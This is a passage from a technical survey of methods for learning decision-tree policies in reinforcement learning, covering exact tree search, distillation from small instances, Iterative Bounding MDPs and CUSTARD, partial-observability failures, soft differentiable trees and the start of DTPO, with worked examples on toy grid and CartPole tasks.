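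This pruning never discards a better tree. For depth-2 trees on CartPole, it cut the number of runs from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. It saved less on a pendulum that has to swing upright, cutting the time from 13.8 seconds to 3.2. Using 100 starting states instead of one made the search only about two to eight times slower, because most bad trees fail on one of the first few states.

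The time still grows exponentially with the size of the tree and the fineness of the grid. At depth 3, the method took 6 seconds on the task of driving a car up a hill with 5 thresholds per input, and 446 seconds with 20. The guarantee covers only the chosen grid and starting states, so a threshold between grid points might do better, and the tree might fail from other starting states. Within those limits, the method can also prove that no tree of the given size reaches the goal. Demirović and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods because they knew of none that offers the same guarantee from a simulator alone.

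### Solving small versions and copying them

Some tasks are too large for any of these searches but come in many sizes, like a network protocol that works for any number of stations. *1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) solves one or a few small versions exactly. It then distills these solutions into a single tree by pooling the optimal actions from the states they reach and fitting the tree with ordinary greedy splitting. The same tree then chooses actions in versions of any size.

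Their simplest example is a chain of k blocks, which has 2k + 3 states. The agent has to take action a in the first state of each block and action b in the second. Solving the version with k = 1 gives three labelled states, enough to learn a tree with one test. That tree is optimal for every k, including k = 10¹⁵, when the MDP would be too large to store.

On standard benchmarks, the trees were near-optimal in 13 of 21 cases, and learning one usually took less than five seconds. The method can't prove that a tree is optimal for a large version of a problem. But computing a fixed tree's return is much easier than finding the best policy, and it gives a guaranteed lower bound on what the best policy can achieve.

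The method fails when the right behaviour changes with size. In the shared-channel model, one goal is for all stations to send their messages without a collision. With five stations, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.70 and the copied tree with 0.05, because the tree can test only the stations that were in the small version. In the Pac-Man model, behaviour that avoids the ghosts for a few steps does not reliably avoid them for 25. The tree crashes with probability 0.87, although 0.55 is possible.

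Some of the successes are impressive. In a model of Mars rovers, the tree matched the optimum of 0.20 on versions where randomly drawn policies scored 0.00. But in at least seven of the 13 near-optimal cases, choosing uniformly at random among the available actions came within 0.01 of the best known value, so the tree had little room to improve on random choice.

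## Can building the tree be turned into a reinforcement learning problem?

Exact search slows down as tasks grow, and a small tree copied from a network can waste its leaves. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) instead makes building the tree part of the agent's task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, often using a neural network, then learns which tests to make and when to stop testing and act.

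### A task that includes the tests

An Iterative Bounding MDP (IBMDP) is a wrapper around an ordinary task, which Topin and colleagues call the base MDP. Its state has two parts. The first is the state of the base task, such as the robot's tile. The second is a lower and an upper bound for each input, which record what the tests so far have revealed. Before any tests, the robot's bounds are 0 and 3 for x and 0 and 2 for y. (Topin and colleagues rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, but the arithmetic is the same.)

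The agent can take any action from the base task, and it can also take information-gathering actions, each of which tests one input. Such an action names an input and a fraction v, and compares the input with the threshold

$$t = l + v\,(u - l)$$

where l and u are the input's current bounds. If the input is at most t, the upper bound drops to t. Otherwise, the lower bound rises to t. The base state doesn't change. The user chooses the number p of evenly spaced fractions. With p = 3, the agent can test an input at a quarter, half or three quarters of its current range, which gives the robot six tests in addition to its four moves. Another version lets the agent choose any fraction between 0 and 1.

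The fractions apply to the current range, so repeated tests divide it more finely. Testing x at three quarters of its range uses the threshold 2.25. If x is below 2.25, the same action then uses the threshold 1.69.

A base action moves the robot exactly as in the original task and resets the bounds to their widest values. This corresponds to reaching a leaf, acting, and returning to the root for the next decision. Here is one full decision for the robot at tile (2,1), where ζ is the reward for a test:

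| Action | Outcome | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | |
| Test y at a quarter of its range | 1 > 0.5 | 0 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | ζ |
| Test x at three quarters of its range | 2 ≤ 2.25 | 0 to 2.25 | 0.5 to 2 | ζ |
| Go right | robot moves to (3,1) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 |

These are the two tests from the robot's original tree, with 2.25 in place of 2.5, which separates the same columns.

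### What a test costs

The reward ζ is usually a small penalty. With ζ = −0.01, the robot's two-test tree makes nine tests on the way to the dock, which lowers its return from 0.656 to 0.584.

A smaller tree gets a higher return. It sends the robot up if y ≤ 1.5 and right otherwise. This is a best action on every tile, and the robot still docks in five moves, but it makes only five tests, so the return is 0.615. An agent that solves the IBMDP therefore chooses this tree over the two-test tree. A distillation method that copied the original policy exactly would need both tests.

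The penalty applies each time the agent makes a test, so it depends on the average length of the paths the agent follows rather than the total number of nodes. In Lipton's terms, it favors trees whose individual decisions are easy to follow. The user has to choose ζ without knowing how large a tree it will produce. If the penalty is above 0.16 per test, the robot's best policy makes no tests and never docks. Kohler and colleagues (2026) list the choice of ζ among the method's unsolved problems.

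The IBMDP also needs a second discount factor. The base task's factor, $\gamma_b$, applies after a base action, and $\gamma_w$ applies after a test. If both were 0.9, the robot's one-test tree would have its reward of 1 discounted over nine earlier actions, including tests, which would shrink it to 0.387. Discounting over only the four earlier base actions gives 0.656. With $\gamma_w = 1$, tests add no discounting, and only ζ discourages them.

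### Reading the tree off the policy

The learned policy turns into a tree by recursion:

1. Start with the widest bounds and look up the policy's action for them.
2. If it is a base action, create a leaf with that action.
3. If it is a test, create an internal node with the corresponding threshold. Make two copies of the bounds, one with the upper bound lowered to the threshold and one with the lower bound raised to it.
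4. Build the two subtrees by applying the same procedure to each copy.

The robot's one-test tree takes three lookups, one for the root and one for each leaf. The procedure needs no recorded states and doesn't fit anything, so the tree acts exactly as the network does. The procedure also works at any point during training.

However, this works only for policies that meet the conditions listed in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023). The policy may use only the current bounds, not the base state or any earlier bounds, and it must always choose the same action for the same bounds.

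If the network could also see the tile, it would not need to test anything. At (2,1) it would go right and avoid the penalties, and the result would be an ordinary neural network policy. If it remembered earlier bounds, it could use one root test after going up and another after going right, but a tree has only one root test. If it chose at random, the same node would contain different tests at different times.

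The recursion also runs forever if the policy never stops testing on some branch. This can happen even on a branch that no state reaches, where the network has had no training. Requiring a base action after a fixed number of tests in a row prevents this. But the agent then has to know how many tests it has made, and it can't always work this out from the bounds. With p = 3, the bounds 0 and 0.5 on y can come from one test at a quarter of the range or from two tests in a row at half of it. Kohler and colleagues prove that the count can always be worked out from the bounds if p + 1 is prime. With p = 1, for example, every test halves the range of one input, so the number of tests is the number of halvings.

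### Why the usual learning target fails

Q-learning moves the value of an action towards the same kind of target as fitted Q iteration, the reward plus γ times the best next Q-value. Here the policy's Q-function takes only the bounds as input, and the bounds reset to their widest after every base action. Every base action that doesn't end the episode therefore appears to lead to the same state.

Suppose the robot is at (1,1) and uses the one-test tree for all its later decisions. Ignoring test penalties, going up is worth 0.9² = 0.81 because the robot docks two moves later, and going left is worth 0.656 because it docks four moves later. But neither move earns an immediate reward and both reset the bounds, so both have the same target, 0.9 times the value of the root. The agent can't learn from these targets that going up is better.

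To find a correct target, Topin and colleagues imagine a leaf agent that chooses the base actions and a tree agent that chooses the tests. For the leaf agent, the task moves from one leaf to the next, so the target for its action is the reward plus $\gamma_b$ times the best value in the next leaf. The agent in U-Tree is in the same position, but U-Tree chooses tests with a statistical criterion. For the tree agent, each pass through the tree is a complete episode. It incurs a penalty of ζ for each test, and when it stops, its reward is the leaf agent's estimate of the best base action's value.

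The two agents never choose between the same actions, except that the tree agent has to decide when to stop, and the value of stopping is simply the leaf agent's best value. One Q-function can therefore serve both:

$$\text{base action:}\quad r + \gamma_b \max_{a' \in A_b} Q(o_{\text{leaf}}, a') \qquad\quad \text{test:}\quad \zeta + \gamma_w \max_{a'} Q(o', a')$$

Here $A_b$ is the set of base actions, $o_{\text{leaf}}$ is the set of bounds in the next leaf, and $o'$ is the set of bounds after the test. The only change from ordinary Q-learning is that the update for a base action uses the value at the next leaf instead of the root.

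In the robot's tree, going up from (1,1) leads to the top-row leaf, while going left leads back to the other leaf. If the robot always starts from its usual tile, the values of these leaves settle at 0.833 and 0.682, so the targets are 0.75 for going up and 0.614 for going left. They are now in the right order, but neither is exact because each leaf's value is an average over several tiles.

### A second Q-function that sees everything

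Using the corrected target roughly doubles the computation, because the algorithm has to run its policy through all the tests of the next decision to find the next leaf. The effect of a reward also spreads slowly, since it has to pass from the leaf up through each level of the tree.

Topin and colleagues solve both problems with a second Q-function, $Q_o$, which they call omniscient because its input is the full state, including the tile. The ordinary Q-function still chooses the actions from the bounds alone, and $Q_o$ only supplies the value of the chosen action:

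$$r + \gamma\, Q_o\!\left(s',\; \arg\max_{a} Q(o', a)\right)$$

where s′ is the full next state and o′ contains its bounds. Both functions learn from this target. Since $Q_o$ can tell (1,2) from (0,1), it can learn that the first is worth 0.9 and the second 0.729, and the targets for going up and left become 0.81 and 0.656, which are exact. After training, the user discards $Q_o$, so the final policy still depends only on the bounds.

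Policy-gradient methods need a similar change. PPO, a widely used example, trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. In the IBMDP, the first network receives only the bounds, while the critic receives the full state. Kohler and colleagues (2023) note that the standard formula for the gradient of the return remains valid here. The arrangement resembles a robotics technique in which the critic receives information during training that the robot won't have in use.

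The wrapper tracks the bounds itself and runs the base task one step at a time, so the method needs only a simulator. Kohler and colleagues (2026) correct Vos and Verwer (2024), who wrote that it needs a complete model of the task.

### CUSTARD and VIPER on three small tasks

Topin and colleagues call the whole approach CUSTARD, short for "Constrain Underlying Solution to a Tree; Apply RL to Domain". They combined it with PPO, a variant of DQN (the standard deep version of Q-learning), and MFEC. The first two use neural networks, while MFEC estimates Q-values from the most similar situations in its memory. They compared these with VIPER, which copied either a DQN network or an exact optimal policy.

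All three tasks are tiny:

- CartPole has four inputs, and Topin and colleagues limited every tree to depth 2.
- PrereqWorld is a simplified production task in which making one item may use up others. Every action costs 1 except the one that makes the goal item. The main version has seven yes-or-no inputs, one for each type of item, and so 128 states.
- PotholeWorld is a longer form of the ten-position road from the discussion of distillation, and its only input is the position. The agent drives 50 units in random steps of between 0.5 and 1. Lane 1 pays 10% less than the others, and each of the 34 potholes in lanes 2 and 3 costs 5.

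The table gives averages over 50 trials. The best possible rewards are 200, −4 and 50.

| Method | CartPole reward | PrereqWorld reward | PrereqWorld depth | PotholeWorld reward | PotholeWorld depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, DQN expert | 200.00 | −4.00 | 5.70 | 46.30 | 6.00 |
| VIPER, exact expert | 200.00 | −4.00 | 6.00 | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| CUSTARD with DQN | 198.72 | −4.08 | 4.28 | 46.92 | 5.36 |
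| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.32 | −4.04 | 4.16 | 45.39 | 1.04 |
| CUSTARD with MFEC | 200.00 | −4.00 | 3.92 | 49.18 | 9.74 |

VIPER was perfect in every CartPole trial and CUSTARD nearly so, so CartPole doesn't separate the methods. It does show how much the user has to supply, because the wrapper needs a range for each input. CartPole's speeds have no natural limits, so Topin and colleagues chose narrow ranges by hand, such as −0.14 to 0.14 for the pole's angle. When they used −10 to 10 for every input with PPO, the trees were deeper. With that range and p = 3, two of the three thresholds first available for the angle are −5 and 5, which give the agent no information.

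### PrereqWorld: smaller trees, partly because of the expert

On PrereqWorld, CUSTARD's trees were between one and two levels shallower than VIPER's and earned about the same reward. Topin and colleagues attribute the extra depth of VIPER's trees to its copying unnecessary complexity from the expert.

As in the four-cell grid, this depends on which of several equally good experts VIPER copies. In the seven-item version, the goal item needs two parts, and each part needs one material. The best plan takes five actions, but the agent can work on the two parts in either order. Topin and colleagues had the exact expert break such ties at random, so which part it works on first can vary arbitrarily from one state to another, and a copy needs extra tests to reproduce this. An expert that always finished the first part before starting the second would be much easier to copy. A tree of depth 3 with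 four tests can represent it:

- Is the first part ready? If not, is its material ready? Make the part if it is, and the material if it isn't.
- If the first part is ready, is the second part ready too? If so, make the goal item. If not, is its material ready? Make the part or the material accordingly.

Part of the gap in depth therefore comes from the expert's tie-breaking, and VIPER might have done better with a tidier expert.

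The small tree also shows that CUSTARD didn't find the best solution to the problem it sets up. The plan needs five different actions, so the tree needs at least five leaves, and the agent visits each of these once per episode. This takes at least 12 tests per episode, and only a tree of depth 3 achieves that minimum. CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4, probably because a fourth level can add as little as one test per episode, which lowers a return of about −4 by only 0.01.

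Topin and colleagues then varied the number of items, up to ten (1,024 states), and compared CUSTARD using MFEC against VIPER using the exact expert. Both earned the same reward at every size. CUSTARD's trees were smaller with four or more items, and the difference grew with the number of items. The expert has more arbitrary choices in larger versions, so random tie-breaking probably explains part of this growth too.

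### PotholeWorld: what the discount does

The rewards on PotholeWorld are close together because an agent that stays in lane 1 needs no tests and earns about 45, which leaves only about 5 more points to gain. CUSTARD with MFEC gained about 4.2 of these and VIPER about 1.3. CUSTARD with PPO gained 0.4, so its trees were barely better than a single leaf.

MFEC's trees were not easy to read, though. Avoiding every pothole without using lane 1 takes 17 lane changes, and therefore 17 tests, which would fit in a tree of depth 5 if the thresholds could be anywhere. MFEC's trees had an average depth of almost 10, and the agent still hit some potholes or gave up some reward by using lane 1. The limited choice of thresholds probably accounts for part of the depth. Some lane changes have to happen within a stretch shorter than 0.1, and the agent may need several tests to narrow its position down that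 far.

The difference between PPO and MFEC probably comes more from the settings than from the algorithms. For MFEC, Topin and colleagues set ζ to −0.01 and both discount factors to 1. Choosing the right lane instead of lane 1 gains about 0.075 per move, which outweighs the penalty for a few tests. For PPO and DQN, they set ζ to 0 and both discount factors to 0.99, so each test has no direct penalty but reduces the value of everything the agent has yet to earn by 1%.

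A trip takes about 67 moves. In this IBMDP, staying in lane 1 has a discounted return of about 33.1. An agent that drove perfectly but made one test per move would get at most 27.6, because the tests delay all its later rewards. The best policy is therefore a single leaf, and the PPO trees were close to it. The DQN trees averaged more than five levels and earned more reward on the road, but they were worse solutions to the IBMDP. Topin and colleagues report that PPO found the optimal policy less often with ζ = −0.01. Setting $\gamma_w$ to 1 would have been more promising.

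### Trees with a fixed depth

In another PotholeWorld experiment, Topin and colleagues limited the tree's depth and ran 50 trials at each depth. CUSTARD with MFEC consistently earned more than VIPER with the exact expert. When the tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, CUSTARD used lane 1, while VIPER still trained its tree to imitate an expert that changed lanes constantly, the same imitation gap as on the ten-position road.

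Topin and colleagues designed the task so that pruning the best large tree doesn't give the best small one. The experiment therefore confirms that a pruned tree can be worse than the best small tree and that learning in the IBMDP can avoid this problem, but it's weak evidence about how often the problem matters in tasks that weren't designed to produce it.

CUSTARD also needed a lot of training for such small tasks. The DQN version trained for a million episodes, or at least five million moves on PrereqWorld, whereas VIPER's DQN expert trained for 100,000 steps. The MFEC version used 256,000 episodes for the 128 states of the seven-item PrereqWorld, and Topin and colleagues doubled the number of episodes for each additional item. Even long training doesn't guarantee the best tree. In *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning*,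 Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found that CUSTARD didn't reliably find it for classification tasks with only 16 examples.

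## Why does reinforcement learning often fail to find the tree?

The omniscient Q-function of Topin and colleagues can learn the value of each action in each state. But the agent must still pick one action for all states that share the same bounds, and those states may need different actions. Kohler and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main reason reinforcement learning struggles to find trees in IBMDPs.

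### A policy that can't see the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states can produce the same observation. An IBMDP becomes a POMDP when the policy may use only the bounds. The policy then can't see which tile the robot is on, and at the root of the tree all the tiles look the same.

Agents usually cope with hidden states by remembering earlier observations, but a decision-tree policy must be deterministic and can depend only on the current observation.

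Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, even with all the transition probabilities and rewards known. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximately optimal one unless P = NP.

These are worst-case results about large problems, so they don't explain failures on tiny ones. Kohler and colleagues ran their main tests on the four-cell grid from the discussion of distillation. With one possible test per coordinate, it has nine sets of bounds and six actions. That gives 6⁹ (about ten million) memoryless policies, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all.

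### Two cells that look alike at the root

The agent starts in each cell of the grid equally often, and every move it makes in the goal cell at the bottom right earns a reward of 1, including moves into the wall. The best tree has one test and goes right in the left column and down in the right column.

The discount factor of 0.99 applies to tests as well as moves. A test in the goal cell takes up a step that could have earned 1, so an agent that tests before every move collects its reward only half as often. Without compensation, the one-test tree earns 48.8 in the IBMDP, slightly less than an agent that always goes down. Kohler and colleagues therefore made ζ, the reward for a test, a bonus between 0 and 1. These are the expected returns at ζ = 0.5:

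| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always go down, no tests | 49.8 |
| Test forever, never move | 50.0 |
| One-test tree | 73.9 |
| Unbalanced tree with two tests | 73.6 |
| Go right or down at random, no tests | 98.3 |

The one-test tree is the best deterministic memoryless policy, but a learner that has found it has a reason to leave it. Suppose the agent is at the root and considers going down once without testing. In the goal cell, this gains 0.25, because the agent collects its reward one step earlier. In the bottom-left cell, it loses 0.74, because the agent bumps into the wall. The two cells look identical at the root, so the learner has to average over them:

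$$Q(o,a) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid o)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $P^\pi(s \mid o)$ is the share of the time that an agent following policy π is in state s when it observes o. An agent that follows the one-test tree soon reaches the goal and stays there. With later decisions given less weight, it is in the bottom-left cell for only about one in 200 of its decisions at the root. The average therefore favours skipping the test.

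If the learner makes this change permanent, the agent always goes down and gets stuck in the bottom-left cell in half of all episodes. A test followed by the right move is now worth more on average than going down, about 99 compared with about 50. An algorithm that always switched to the action with the higher average would alternate between the two policies forever.

The Q-values in this calculation are exact for the current policy, but they become out of date when the policy changes, because the change alters which states the agent is in when it sees those bounds. In an ordinary MDP, switching to the action with the higher Q-value never makes the policy worse.

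*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studied this setting before anyone applied it to trees. According to Kohler and colleagues, it showed that the best deterministic memoryless policy may not be best for every observation at once. The grid has a similar conflict between states. From the top-right cell, always going down is worth 99 and the one-test tree is worth 73.9, although the tree is better overall.

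### Why randomness wins

Singh and colleagues also showed that the best memoryless policy can be stochastic, as in the last row of the table. An agent that picks right or down at random always reaches the goal eventually and never uses a step on a test. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) attributes this to randomness partly simulating memory. The gap between stochastic and deterministic memoryless policies can be much larger than in the grid. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent is looking for a printer, and every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average.

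This is a problem for policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities. On the grid, they can improve the return by moving towards the random policy and away from the tree. To get a tree, the user then has to keep only the most probable action in each set of bounds. Doing this to the random policy leaves an agent that always goes right or always goes down, and the return falls from 98.3 to 49.8.

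Part of the random policy's lead comes from the discounting of tests. In the original grid, where tests take no time, the one-test tree earns 99.0 and the random policy earns 98.3. The experiment therefore makes random behaviour look better than it is in the task the user cares about. Topin and colleagues' separate discount factor for tests would have removed this distortion.

### What asymmetric learning can fix

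Topin and colleagues train a policy that sees only the bounds, together with a second Q-function or a critic that sees the full state. This approach is called asymmetric reinforcement learning. In its actor-critic form, the policy is the actor. Other researchers have developed the theory of these methods for POMDPs, but Kohler and colleagues were the first to connect them with IBMDPs.

A critic that sees the full state can tell the goal from the bottom-left cell, so it can learn both the gain of 0.25 and the loss of 0.74. The policy still has to combine them into one choice, and the right weights depend on the policy itself. Kohler and colleagues point to recent asymmetric algorithms with better theoretical guarantees, but these need an estimate of $P^\pi(s \mid o)$ for every candidate policy. This would take many simulated episodes each time the policy changes, so Kohler and colleagues left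 these algorithms to future work.

### Learning a tree with one test

Kohler and colleagues (2026) tested six algorithms on the grid: the standard and asymmetric versions of Q-learning, Sarsa (which updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, not the best one) and a policy-gradient method. All six stored their values or probabilities in tables, so no neural network could introduce errors. They trained each one 100 times on each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, a range where the one-test tree is almost always the best.

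No algorithm found that tree often. The most common result was a tree with no tests, and at ζ = 0.5 Q-learning returned one in almost all of its 100 runs. Such a tree earns about a third less than the best one. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-test tree more often than the standard versions.

A second experiment fixed ζ at 0.5 and varied the settings, such as learning rates and the amount of exploration. Kohler and colleagues tried 192 combinations for Q-learning and 768 for its asymmetric version, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. They compared three problems:

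- In the original grid, Q-learning found an optimal policy in about 50% of runs.
- In the IBMDP with the full state visible, it also succeeded in about 50%.
- In the IBMDP with only the bounds visible, it found the one-test tree in 3%.

The second and third problems have the same states, actions and rewards, so the drop from 50% to 3% comes from hiding the agent's cell. But hiding the cell also changes what the agent has to learn. When it can see its cell, the best policy makes no tests, so the agent only has to solve the original grid.

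The 3% is an average over good and bad settings, and a careful user would do better. With their best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa both found the tree in ten runs out of ten, while the policy-gradient method found it in four. The perfect scores probably overstate the methods' reliability somewhat, because each is the best of 768 combinations of settings. If every combination had a true success rate of 60%, four or five of them would still score ten out of ten by luck. But the scores do show that reinforcement learning can find the tree. The computation required is the more serious concern, since Kohler and colleagues note that success on four cells might take a million steps, and a user with a new task wouldn't know which settings to pick.

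Earlier work gave reasons to expect better results. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Loch and Singh showed that Sarsa(λ) can find good memoryless policies. Sarsa(λ) uses eligibility traces, which pass a reward directly back to earlier actions and so depend less on misleading value estimates. Kohler and colleagues tested traces, but the best combinations of settings for both asymmetric algorithms had them switched off.

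### CartPole again

In the supplementary material to the 2026 paper, which may not have been peer reviewed, Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce CUSTARD's near-perfect scores on CartPole, where the maximum is 200. Topin and colleagues hadn't said how they limited the tree's depth or which activation functions their networks used, so Kohler and colleagues tried several options and ran each 20 times.

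The best PPO version averaged 139 and the best DQN version 53. Runs varied widely. The best trees scored 175 and 160, but the most common ones, which always took the same action or repeated the same test forever, scored about 10. Trees copied from a neural network were much more consistent. A typical one scored 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200.

The original scores are weak evidence that the method works reliably, because a second team with the same task and similar settings couldn't get close to them. The scores may still be correct, since some of the missing details may have mattered.

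### Sixteen points and a neural network

Three years earlier, Kohler and colleagues (2023) had found similar failures on seven classification tasks. Each task has 16 points in a 4×4 arrangement, two input features and two classes, and a balanced tree of depth 2 classifies every point correctly. The MDP version resembles the one in Grand-Clément and colleagues' hardness proof, except that after each answer the episode continues with another random point, whatever the agent does.

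Asymmetric PPO did not reliably find the best tree, and neither did asymmetric TRPO, a related actor-critic method whose updates follow the true gradient more closely. Each method ran five times on each task, with two learning rates.

To find out why, they built a version with no approximation at all. It stored the policy in a table and computed the Q-values and the gradient exactly. This version always found the best tree. They then put the neural networks back one at a time:

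- With a network for the policy, the return settled at a suboptimal level after a few iterations.
- With a network for the Q-function, some runs found the best tree and many didn't.

Asymmetric PPO often ended with a tree that had no tests. Kohler and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when the agent doesn't yet know what to do after a test. A test is only worthwhile if good actions follow it, so guessing a class right away looks better. The policy makes tests less and less probable at the root. Because the gradient for each action is proportional to its probability, the probability of testing recovers very slowly. The exact version stagnated for a while before escaping, but with errors in the Q-values, the learner may never escape.

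The two studies therefore found different causes. In the 2023 tasks, the agent's guesses don't affect which point comes next, so the averages can't shift as they do in the four-cell grid. Approximation errors were enough to cause failure there. The 2026 grid experiments used tables, so neural network approximation errors can't have caused those failures. A neural network learning a control task such as CartPole in an IBMDP faces both problems.

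### Why fitting a tree to labels is fully observable

Kohler and colleagues (2023) turned the classification version into an ordinary MDP by using the random choice of the next point. Because the agent's actions don't influence the next point, each point's share within a set of bounds, $P^\pi(s \mid o)$, is its share of the data within those bounds and doesn't depend on the policy π. The bounds can therefore serve as the full state of a new MDP, the Observation-IBMDP.

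In the CART example, for instance, six of the ten tiles have the label "right" and four have "up". If the agent earns 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, answering "right" at the root has an expected reward of 0.6. Testing y ≤ 0.5 leads to the bottom-row bounds with probability 0.3, because three of the ten tiles are in that row, and to the other bounds with probability 0.7. Answering "up" in the bottom row earns 1, and answering "right" in the rest of the grid earns 6/7 on average. These probabilities and expected rewards stay the same whatever the agent does, so the tests and answers form an MDP in which nothing relevant is hidden.

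Kohler and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in this MDP earns the same return as the best tree in the IBMDP. An ordinary algorithm can therefore find the tree.

The argument fails when the robot moves. Under its original two-test tree, the robot visits four tiles with y above 0.5, all in the middle row. Under the one-test tree that moves it up until it reaches the top row, it also visits four such tiles, but three are in the top row. The average value of going up when y is above 0.5 depends on which tree the robot follows, so no fixed table of rewards and transitions can describe the problem.

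The 2026 paper tests this contrast with a classification version of the four-cell grid, in which the agent labels four points and the best tree has one test. Q-learning, Sarsa and the policy-gradient method all consistently found the best tree. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for their view that partial observability is the main obstacle.

That test is very easy, though. In an April 2023 report by Kohler and colleagues, tabular Q-learning and Sarsa failed on five of the 16-point tasks even when the tasks were fully observable. Policy iteration, which repeatedly computes a policy's exact values and uses them to improve it, solved them consistently. Full observability therefore makes it possible to use a reliable method, but other reinforcement learning algorithms can still fail.

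It also doesn't remove the computational difficulty, because the number of possible sets of bounds grows quickly with the number of tests. With d inputs, p thresholds per input and at most M tests in a row, there can be up to (2pd)^M sets. For a dataset with 13 inputs, one threshold each and four tests in a row, the limit is 456,976. Policy iteration soon becomes impractical, so the April report switched to a version of DQN with a fixed maximum depth. This version produced trees with 2 to 8 tests on three standard datasets, where CUSTARD tended to produce very small or very large trees.

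For the same class of problems, Kohler and colleagues also developed a policy iteration method that adds up the advantages from all earlier rounds, so that errors in individual rounds tend to average out. They prove that its return approaches the best tree's return as the number of rounds grows. They have no such proof for tasks where actions affect the next state, and they describe that case as an open problem.

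### Does the problem affect other direct methods?

Kohler and colleagues (2026) conclude that trying to overcome partial observability looks like a bad research direction. They recommend imitation learning, or direct methods that fix the shape of the tree in advance. Their evidence against learning in IBMDPs is fairly strong, because the failures occur even on a problem as small as four cells and one test. Their evidence against optimising trees for reward in general is much weaker, because their experiments test only one way to do that.

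The exact methods of Vos and Verwer and of Andriushchenko and colleagues evaluate trees by their true return. They don't have to average values over states that look alike, and they can't rank always going down, at 49.8, above the best tree.

The method of Xiong and colleagues is more vulnerable because the values it holds fixed in each round go out of date when the tree changes. It reduces the harm by keeping the best tree from any round, and a learner in an IBMDP could do the same. This would preserve a good tree once the learner had found one, but it wouldn't help a learner that only ever found trees without tests.

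Better algorithms for memoryless policies may also exist. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) searches for deterministic memoryless policies without gradients, and reports that this takes substantially less computation than policy-gradient methods on its target problems. It also cites experiments that cast doubt on how often stochastic policies outperform deterministic ones. Kohler and colleagues didn't include this approach in their comparison.

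A tree with a fixed shape avoids part of the difficulty. It receives the full state and runs all its tests within a single step, so the agent never has to decide at the root whether another test is worth the delay. The states in each leaf still have to share an action, and how often the agent visits each state still depends on the whole tree. But a policy-gradient method can adjust all the tests and leaves together, using the return of complete episodes, if it can get a useful gradient from a hard threshold.

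## Can a tree with hard thresholds be trained by policy gradients?

Hard thresholds give a policy-gradient method no slope to follow, so one answer is to soften the tests while the tree is learning. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, train trees whose internal nodes compute

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \varphi)}}$$

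where β holds a weight for each input, φ is the threshold, and α sets how steeply the output rises from 0 to 1. The node sends a share μ of the decision down one branch and the rest down the other. Every leaf contributes to the action probabilities in proportion to the share that reaches it, so all the parameters have gradients.

Silva and colleagues also compared Q-learning with policy gradients on a chain of four states where the best threshold is 2.5. Q-learning's update fell to zero at five thresholds, so training could stop at a bad one. The policy gradient fell to zero only at 2.465. Based on this one toy problem, they recommended policy gradients for soft trees.

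A soft tree is difficult to read because each node weighs all the inputs and every path contributes to each decision. Silva and colleagues therefore convert it to a hard tree after training. They keep only the input with the largest weight at each node, divide the node's threshold by that weight, and keep only the most probable action at each leaf.

### Rounding a single node

Suppose the robot's policy is a soft tree whose single node has weights of 2 on the column x and −5 on the row y, a threshold of 0 and a steepness of 5. The action is always up at one leaf and always right at the other. This is a soft version of the oblique test that reproduces the robot's original tree. At (3,1), next to the dock, the robot goes up with probability 0.993, and its expected return from the start is 0.656, the best possible.

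Rounding the node keeps only its largest weight, the 2 on the column, so the test becomes "is x above 0?". The robot goes right, then up twice, and then pushes against the top wall forever. If we instead keep the weight with the largest absolute value, the robot goes up in the bottom row and right everywhere else. This tree's action differs from the soft tree's preferred action on only one tile, (3,1), but there the robot pushes against the right-hand wall forever. Both rounded trees have a return of 0. Making the node steeper before rounding wouldn't help, because the failure comes from dropping an input.

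A good hard tree with one test does exist. It goes up if y ≤ 1.5 and right otherwise. Training did not push the soft tree toward it because the soft tree was already optimal. Rounding is in effect a crude form of distillation with the soft tree as the expert, so it can cause the same kind of gap.

Rounding a trained soft tree to hard thresholds can also make its tests useless. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows a soft CartPole tree whose root computes −1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart velocity + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × pole velocity + 0.99. The largest positive weight is on the pole angle, so the rounded test checks whether the angle is above −1.05 radians. CartPole ends the episode when the pole leans by about 0.21 radians, so the answer is always yes and half the tree is unreachable.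 In the paper's experiments, rounding lowered the average CartPole score of soft trees from 500 to 128.

### DTPO: take the gradient step on the outputs, then refit the tree

The 2024 method of Vos and Verwer, called DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), keeps the tests hard throughout training. It applies the gradient to the action probabilities that the tree outputs, which are ordinary numbers, and leaves the thresholds to a standard tree-growing algorithm. The first tree is a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. Each round then has six steps:

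1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps, drawing each action from the probabilities in the leaf that the state reaches.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, which is roughly how much better it turned out than the critic predicted.
3. For each recorded state, move the output probabilities one gradient step in the direction that favours actions with positive advantages. The results are the targets.
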